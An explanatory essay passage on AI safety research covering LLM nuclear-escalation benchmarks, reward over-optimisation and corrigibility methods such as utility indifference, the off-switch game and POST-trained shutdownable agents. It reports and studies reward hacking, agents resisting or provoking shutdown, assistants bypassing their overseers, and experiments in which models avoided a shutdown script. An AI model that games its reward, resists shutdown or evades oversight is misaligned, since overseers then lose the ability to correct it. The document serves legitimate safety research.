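*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduced the crisis to one decision. A model advises a nuclear-armed country that can destroy a defenceless opponent without risk of retaliation. In one version the country is already winning, so the attack is unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

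Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction itself also had an effect. Without it, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs, though it would presumably have done all its analysis in English anyway. The prompt also said that the country's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. A model that launches under these rules may be following the game as described, much as Helmer's players did.

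*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which were expanded into 9,514 prompts by varying the countries and wording. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea.

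All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. That is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a model that gives its most common answer 85 per cent of the time will give it five times in a row only 44 per cent of the time. But anyone who asks a model once may get an unusual answer without knowing it.

Comparisons between versions of a game can be more reliable than the rate of war in any one version. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on 320 simulations with four models that differed widely in how often they went to war. Adding powers to the game raised the rate of war for all four, by 5 to 30 percentage points. When a change has an effect in the same direction on very different models, that effect is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

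Experiments like these can show a defence ministry how a particular model behaves as an adviser and which instructions make it more aggressive, provided the model's behaviour does not depend on signs that it is being tested. They provide no new information about how China, Russia or any other government would behave, even though the 380,560 answers measure eight models very precisely. Replaying the SIGMA games with language models would not validate the models either, because their training text includes how the Vietnam War ended.

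A better check is to give models and experienced people the same fictional crisis. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with a conflict between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the national-security experts and made different choices when the scenario changed.

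## Choosing how hard to optimise a proxy reward

A developer who trains a language model on a proxy reward has to decide how hard to optimise it. At first, higher scores usually come with better answers. If training continues, the model starts to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. RAND's bomber study also ranked its options by a flawed criterion, but a training run can search through far more options.

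### The closeness penalty

The usual safeguard is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. In slightly simplified symbols, the standard objective in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, is to find the model π that maximises

E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer, *r* is the proxy reward, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and β is a number the engineers choose. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model differs from π₀. It is the natural logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the answers the trained model gives, and is measured in nats. If a model always gives an answer it used to give 1 per cent of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

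The penalty makes sense because developers usually train the reward model on answers from the starting model, so the reward model's scores are most reliable for similar answers.

For a given β, the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*^(*r*/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model starts out giving a good answer 70 per cent of the time, an evasive one 29.9 per cent, and one that fools the reward model 0.1 per cent. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 6, but their true values are 1, 0 and −1.

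| β | Good | Evasive | Fools the reward model | Average score | Average true value | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 1.4% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 11% | 15% | 1.66 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.2% | 97% | 5.84 | −0.94 | 6.5 |

A little training helps, but halving β twice more ruins the model. Engineers can check the average score at any time, but to measure the true value they need people to judge new answers. They also have to choose β before they know that the third answer exists.

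### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which limits optimisation and comes with a guarantee. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy reward, and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a system that maximises expected utility.

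The guarantee follows in two steps, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out formally. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in ordinary behaviour and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction *q* and scales up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely:

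*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm from each action that the proxy reward leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

So the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour. The main attraction of the idea is that nobody has to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

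Suppose an AI system chooses among trading plans. Profits from ordinary plans follow a bell curve with a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $1 million. One plan in 100,000 causes a market crash that costs other people $10 billion, so the expected harm of ordinary trading is $100,000 per plan. In the worst case, the plan that causes the crash is also the most profitable.

| *q* | Average profit | Expected harm, worst case |
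|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | $1.0 million | $0.1 million |
| 0.1 | $2.8 million | $1 million |
| 0.01 | $3.7 million | $10 million |
| 0.001 | $4.4 million | $100 million |
| 0.00001 | $5.5 million | $10 billion |

Profit rises slowly as *q* shrinks because very good plans are rare. The limit on harm rises tenfold at each of the first three steps, and in the last row the system always causes the crash. A *q* of 0.1 is worth using here, but 0.01 might not be.

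The guarantee also weakens as the ordinary behaviour becomes more harmful. If one plan in 1,000 caused a crash, the expected harm with a *q* of 0.1 could reach $100 million. The closeness penalty has the same weakness. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), when an automatic checker supplies the reward, the penalty keeps hacking rare only if the starting model rarely hacks and the divergence stays small.

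Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 makes ten choices, a particular sequence of choices can become ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A language model that writes one word at a time would therefore have to apply the method to whole answers.

Finally, the proof assumes that hidden effects are harmful or neutral. If half of all ordinary trading plans do $100 million of hidden good and half do $100 million of hidden harm, their average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer might pick only the harmful plans. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of ordinary behaviour has any guarantee.

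Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a robot hop, and playing video pinball. On all three, the quantilizers did better than systems that maximised the proxy reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

Developers already use a similar method called best-of-*n*. The model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can be kept only if it is among the *n*, so no answer becomes more than *n* times as likely as when the model writes just one. The expected harm is therefore also at most *n* times as high.

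### Measuring over-optimisation

Neither the penalty nor the quantilizer shows where quality will start to fall. At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people for enough judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. Its "gold" scores determined the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models on most of these pairs, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score of the language model's answers.

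The gold score rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* for constants fitted to the data, two simple formulas described the curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The first curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that value, where the divergence is four times as large. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.2, the peak would come at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers.

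Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats, and the formula still fit the results.

Larger proxy models and more data delayed or reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model five times as large reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence. The gold score at any given divergence was about the same with or without the closeness penalty, so the penalty did little more than stop training early. The team warned that other training settings might give a different result.

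Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on people's preferences and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them well, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Half of any gain in the score is real, so choosing higher scores always helps. Gao and colleagues suspected instead that the reward models were failing on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model will then write answers much longer than anyone wants.

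### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the closeness penalty can fail completely. The paper treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The result applies when the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are rare but not exponentially rare, while true utility has no such tail. A model can then stay as close as you like to the starting model and earn as much reward as you like, with almost no gain in true utility.

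To see how, suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*³. Each row of this table describes a model that gives answers with very large errors slightly more often and otherwise behaves as before.

| Size of error | Share of answers before | Share after | Contribution to average score | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 | 1 in a thousand | 10% | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Over 100 | 1 in a million | 2% | 3 | 0.18 |
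| Over 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.4% | 6 | 0.06 |
| Over 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.08% | 12 | 0.016 |

Each model has a higher reward and a smaller penalty than the one above it. If the chance of an error larger than *t* were *e*^(−*t*), a light tail, gaining 12 from errors over 10,000 would require about 12 nats.

The penalty doesn't reflect the danger because it averages the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. In the last row, the bad answers have become 800 million times as likely, but the model gives them so rarely that they barely affect the average. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely, which would be one answer in ten billion.

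*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence. One version takes the logarithm of the average ratio instead of the average of the logarithms. For the four models in the table it gives 2.4, 6.0, 9.7 and 13.4, so the penalty now grows with the size of the errors. The strictest version counts only the largest ratio, which is what a quantilizer limits. The stricter penalty kept the proxy closer to the gold score than the usual penalty did in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on the reward.

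Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. When the larger one scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret. The team also used a program to search for text with extreme scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1 per cent of the time would move about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is fairly good evidence that those two models don't have the problem, though no search could cover every possible text.

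A more encouraging companion theorem shows that relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of true utility. But quality fell in the OpenAI experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors were not independent, because features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make answers worse. If so, neither theorem describes ordinary over-optimisation.

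### Finding the breaking point in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. It argues that a written objective never captures exactly what its developers want, and that training never achieves the objective exactly. With enough optimisation, even a small gap of either kind can lead to serious harm. Because nobody can tell beforehand how much optimisation is too much, the paper predicts that unlimited optimisation will end with systems that pursue the wrong goals and resist correction.

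The claim that nobody can locate the breaking point is too strong for the cases that researchers have measured. OpenAI's formula predicted part of the curve before anyone had seen it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, went on to ask how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

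σ √( 2 · min{ *K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*) } )

where *K* is the permitted divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality. Once *K* passes the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the limit. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the square root of ln *M* explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score. Plain ln *M* did nearly as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The team found each peak by checking the gold score at many settings. Engineers can use this law to adjust the limit as they collect more data, but they still need trustworthy judgements to set it initially.

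Such judgements may not be available for the systems that worry Maier and colleagues. People may be unable to assess a very capable model's work, or the model may learn to manipulate whoever assesses it. Gao and colleagues expected that their formulas might not hold if a model did this. The argument for a limit is much stronger when such judgements are unavailable.

It is still unclear what the limit would be. KL divergence does not work as a general unit, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-*n* for a similar improvement. The argument also needs to explain why a model that performs badly would resist correction. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that critics dispute whether capable systems will inevitably seek to preserve themselves and gain power.

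### What changed in training

The OpenAI measurements and the heavy-tail theorem helped to explain an existing practice, since developers were already using the closeness penalty by 2020. Some developers have since dropped the penalty for tasks that a program can check. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason, removes it because such models have to move a long way from where they start. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, because reward models are prone to hacking.

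*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models also left the penalty out for tasks of this kind. It cites the OpenAI experiments as evidence that the penalty may not improve performance. The measurements therefore probably had some influence, but the reason given for DAPO was practical.

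Removing the penalty does not always work. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without it, and a β of 0.0001 prevented this. A penalty that weak probably stabilised training rather than preventing reward hacking, which still occurred. The model sometimes left its reasoning blank, and when the researchers added a length reward, it padded some answers with extra formatting marks.

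Other researchers are trying to replace the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues steer training away from narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to the model would sharply lower the score, because they think hacks often occur there. In their experiments, this worked better than the penalty and stopped a small model from fooling an AI judge of mathematics. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-*n* but lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers.

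There is much less evidence that quantilizers have changed how developers train models. The essay *when to use quantilization* calls them one of the best innovations in AI safety but says the field has paid them little attention. Gao and colleagues cite Taylor's paper only as related work, even though the same kind of limit applies to best-of-*n*.

The heavy-tail theorem is more useful as a warning about future rewards, since the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to meet its condition. Engineers can check for that condition before they rely on a closeness penalty. The obvious remedy for heavy tails is to cap the reward, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this can create a new error. Financial returns have heavy tails, and a trading system with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

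## Getting an AI system to accept shutdown

Limits on optimisation make a flawed proxy reward less dangerous, but developers also need to be able to stop a system once they find a fault. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explained that an off switch might not be enough, because a system that maximises expected utility can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to run. A capable system therefore has a reason to disable the switch or mislead the people who control it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had already imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of trouble. To prevent this, a sufficiently capable system would only have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard.

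Soares and colleagues, most of whom worked at MIRI, looked for a utility function that would give an agent with a shutdown button these five properties:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause one.
- It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

They meant the button as a small model of the wider problem of building a system that accepts correction. They did not expect anyone to fit one to a real system.

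### Utility indifference

Suppose an agent expects to do work worth 100 if nobody presses the shutdown button, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will. The designers also give it a score for shutting down on command. By giving up work worth 10, the agent can either obstruct the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or provoke people into pressing it, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. The table shows the expected utility of each choice.

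| Score for shutting down | Do neither | Obstruct | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 |

If the agent's score for being shut down is too low, it obstructs the button, and if the score is too high, it provokes a press, perhaps by doing something alarming. A shutdown score of 100 works only while the agent also expects 100 from continuing its work. If that expected score rises to 150, obstructing the button becomes the best choice again.

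Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the score automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent gets its ordinary utility *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets the shutdown utility *U*ₛ plus a correction that depends on its earlier action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[ *U*ₙ | no press, *a* ] − E[ *U*ₛ | press, *a* ]

The correction makes the two cases equally good on average. In the example, the agent now expects 100 if it leaves the button alone and 90 if it interferes in either direction, so it doesn't interfere. The correction is already fixed by the time someone presses the button, so the agent then does best by shutting down.

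However, the correction also compensates the agent for damage to the shutdown mechanism. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and making them stop when someone presses the button would take one unit of work. Without that feature, the machines would keep running after the agent shut down. *U*ₛ would fall sharply, but *f* would rise by the same amount, so the agent would leave the feature out to save the unit of work.

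The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead to strange plans. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so its expected utility given no press is 10, and it builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its button might do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press it.

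Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might remove the incentive to build the arm. They saw the construction problem as harder, because compensating the agent is central to the method, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) keeps a goal but makes that goal shutdown, so that the system does useful work as a means of reaching it. The last row of the table describes the obvious danger, which Goldstein argues designers can overcome.

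### The off-switch game

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the system uncertain about what people want. In their off-switch game, a system and a person share a payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The system can act, shut down, or defer to the person, who then allows or blocks the action.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and shutting down is worth 0. A person who knows the action's value allows it only when it is good, so deferring to that person has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The system defers because the person has information it lacks.

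Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This falls to zero at *e* = 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If the person is wrong more often than that, the system does better by shutting down. That outcome is safe, but it depends on the system starting out doubtful about the action. The next table repeats the calculation for more confident systems.

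| Chance that the action is good | Act | Defer | Deferring stops paying when *e* reaches | What the system does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% | Shuts down |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% | Acts without asking |

A system that is 99 per cent sure its action is right should ignore anyone who is wrong more than one time in fifty. Even a perfect judge would raise the expected payoff by only 0.2, so a small penalty for taking up the person's time would also stop the system from asking. If the system's confidence is mistaken, it stops deferring to people when they most need to intervene.

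Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection. Uncertainty makes a system defer only on the questions its designers left open. Suppose designers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction but leave it uncertain about what produces satisfaction. It would study which drugs work best, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### When each side has part of the facts

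The original game also assumes that the person has all the information the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

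| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person has to decide whether to allow the code to run knowing only the version. Running it has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on version 2.0, and the policy's average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and defers only when the code is new. Under the best policy available, then, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though it wants the same thing as the person and the person is perfectly rational.

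The assistant isn't doing anything wrong here, since bypassing the person is in the person's interest. But an outsider could not easily distinguish it from an assistant that bypassed people for bad reasons. Developers who want a system to defer because they, the developers, are unsure of its goals cannot rely on shared payoffs to make it defer.

If the assistant could report which code it had, the person would allow the two good combinations and the pair would get 2, so the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the person more information, giving the system less, or letting them exchange only a few messages makes the system defer less often.

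### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extended the off-switch game to many steps and trained systems to play it. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. A control layer around the system chooses whether to play the action or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and the person oversees.

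Overman and Bayati's main theorem covers games in which one shared function measures how much either player gains by changing its own behaviour. It also assumes that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. Under those conditions, if the AI gains by playing instead of asking at some step, the person does not lose. When both players have the same reward, this is true by definition. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the match between the AI's reward and the person's interests, and getting designers to achieve that match is much of the aim of alignment. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification for the control layer, which is reasonable because designers choose that layer's reward.

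They also prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and neither player can safely reduce that oversight by changing its policy alone. If each correction lowers performance by at most ε and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 10.

That limit is not very reassuring in their first experiment, where the reward for reaching the goal was only 10. After a program had learned to cross a grid, the researchers put lava across its route in three places. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but did not know the way, so it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so a check was worthwhile if it had more than about a 0.4 per cent chance of keeping the program out of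 the lava. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the players ended up intervening on 28 per cent of steps.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant has to use tools such as email or a smart lock to follow unclear instructions. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one as the AI and one as the overseer, were trained on 114 scenarios and tested on the other 30. The AI asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, while the overseer checked at 99.8 per cent of risky steps and 2.7 per cent of safe ones.

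These are good results for telling risky steps from safe ones, but a language model played the human reviewer. Real reviewers get tired and may approve things without reading them. The researchers had also labelled the risky steps and set the probability and severity of harm at each, so the training reward used information that a developer would seldom have.

### Why an agent's preferences matter

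The off-switch and oversight games both try to give the system a good reason to defer. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, started instead from the question of which agents would leave a shutdown button alone even if their goals were bad. Thornley's main theorem on the problem, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
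- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
- Shifting probability between outcomes it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans by working backwards from later choices, as in dynamic programming.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

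An agent like this will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, or to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. It is safe only if it has no preference between the two.

In standard decision theory, that condition is fragile. If an agent has complete preferences and prefers neither of two options, it must value them exactly equally, so the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. For example, an agent that values a short run producing 5 units and a long run producing 8 equally will prefer the long run if that run produces 9 instead.

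People often have incomplete preferences. Someone who can't decide between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea may still be undecided after the mountain hotel takes $5 off the bill. Thornley proposed training AI systems to have a much stronger version of this incompleteness, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until shutdown. A POST agent can prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one, however much better either becomes.

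"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it over the other, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. One worry is that an agent that chooses at random between a short and a long life might resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Whether it resists or allows shutdown, it has some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one, as in this example.

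| | Output if shutdown is early | Output if shutdown is late | Chance that it is late | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 30 | 10% | 12 |
| Resist shutdown | 9 | 29 | 90% | 27 |

Resisting uses up one unit of output but makes a long run much more likely. An agent that maximises expected output resists. A POST agent compares the two options separately for each length, and allowing shutdown is better in both columns. The argument also assumes that an agent with no preference between two outcomes will not give up anything to make one more likely, just as a person who likes two prizes equally would not pay to improve the odds of winning one over the other. Thornley calls the resulting behaviour neutrality. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), revised in July 2026, proves the stronger result that, under additional conditions, the agent maximises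 expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths.

The argument works even if the agent has terrible goals, as long as resisting shutdown means giving up something it values. It does not cover resistance that requires no such sacrifice. For example, an agent might put a building on top of its shutdown button because that was the best site. It might also create other agents that resist, which was one of the flaws in utility indifference. In a reply, the research team concedes that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't do this. The team expects that an agent would find it easiest to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. It also argues that a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

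### A reward for varying the length

To train agents this way, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called DReST. The agent plays the same environment many times without being able to tell which run it is in. In run *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *m* is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the length it chose, so a perfect short run earns as much as a perfect long one. There are *k* available lengths, and the agent has already chosen this one *n* times. An agent that divided its choices evenly would have chosen it (*i* − 1)/*k* times. Since λ is between 0 and 1, choosing a length more often than that lowers the reward.

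With two runs, two lengths and λ at 0.9, a perfect first run earns 1. A perfect second run earns 0.95 if it repeats the first length and 1.05 if it uses the other. An agent that always picks the same length gets 1.95 in total. Alternating would earn 2.05, but the agent cannot remember its first choice, so its best strategy is to choose at random with equal odds, for an average of just over 2.

The first experiments, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, 2025), used very simple agents that collected coins in small grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on similar grids. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent visits a button that delays shutdown. The team measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the run length it chose, and neutrality as the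 entropy of that choice. With two possible lengths, the entropy is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

On new grids, the two kinds of DReST agent scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. An agent that chose one length 79 per cent of the time would also score about 0.75 for neutrality, so these agents were still some way from an even split between lengths. Surprisingly, they were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than agents trained on an ordinary reward. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, which suggests that choosing at random helped prevent overfitting.

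A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* added a more demanding test of two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each offering good and bad options for both a short and a long trajectory. On 500 prompts about unfamiliar tasks, both models almost always avoided the bad options. Qwen's average probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 99.5 to 48.7 per cent, and Llama's from 79 to 50 per cent.

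The team then gave the models 500 prompts with the same structure as the table of outputs above. A model could raise its expected score by making a longer run more likely, but doing so lowered its score for each run length. Neither model had trained on choices like this.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
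| Prompts on which influencing was the most likely choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The choice between these measures matters because a model that always gives its most likely answer would almost never interfere, while a model that samples its answers, as deployed models often do, would interfere 30 per cent of the time in Qwen's case. At that rate, the chance of it interfering at least once in ten independent opportunities is 97 per cent. In theory, a neutral agent never gives anything up to influence shutdown, so the models have moved towards neutrality without reaching it.

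Control tests also suggest that the two models learned different things. When influencing shutdown gave a better score for every length, a neutral agent should have chosen it. Qwen generally did, but Llama still tended not to. Llama may have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone" than to Thornley's condition. That might be just as safe, but nobody could use the theorem to explain why or to predict what Llama would do in other situations.

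### Objections and replies

Thorstad's main practical objection is that neutrality makes agents less competent. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 10. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets 10. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 5.5, and in other examples the gap can be arbitrarily large. Yet both agents get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares an agent only with others that chose the same length.

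The researchers accept that their measure differs from what most people mean by usefulness. They reply that a neutral agent that doesn't know how long it will run still works hard in whatever time it gets, like a person who is certain that nothing they do will affect when they die. This answers part of the objection, but if designers counted a flat battery as shutdown, a neutral robot would have no reason to spend time recharging. Designers would therefore have to define shutdown narrowly. The team plans to measure neutral agents' performance without adjusting for length but has not yet done so.

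Thorstad also argues that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A system that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, because the request is evidence that something is wrong and because the system may dislike disobeying. This describes a system with mostly sound goals well, but Thornley's proposal is a safeguard for systems without them. The drugging example shows that a system can understand a request and still have a reason to refuse it. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe. The safeguard's value depends on how likely such a badly trained system is, which neither of them can estimate from a theorem.

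The evidence from existing models is mixed. Thorstad describes experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that a script was about to shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply. Much of the resistance probably came from confusion about which instruction took priority. Neither outcome could cause harm, so the experiments are weak evidence about what models would do when the stakes are high.

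Generalisation is a problem for both sides. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered an agent in a situation unlike its training, and assumed it was equally likely to have learned any reward function that fitted the training. For every such function that favours shutdown, others favour a state the agent can keep returning to. If there are many such states, a patient agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because real models learn general features. For example, a model that has learned not to steal an ordinary snake will not steal an albino one just because it has never seen one.

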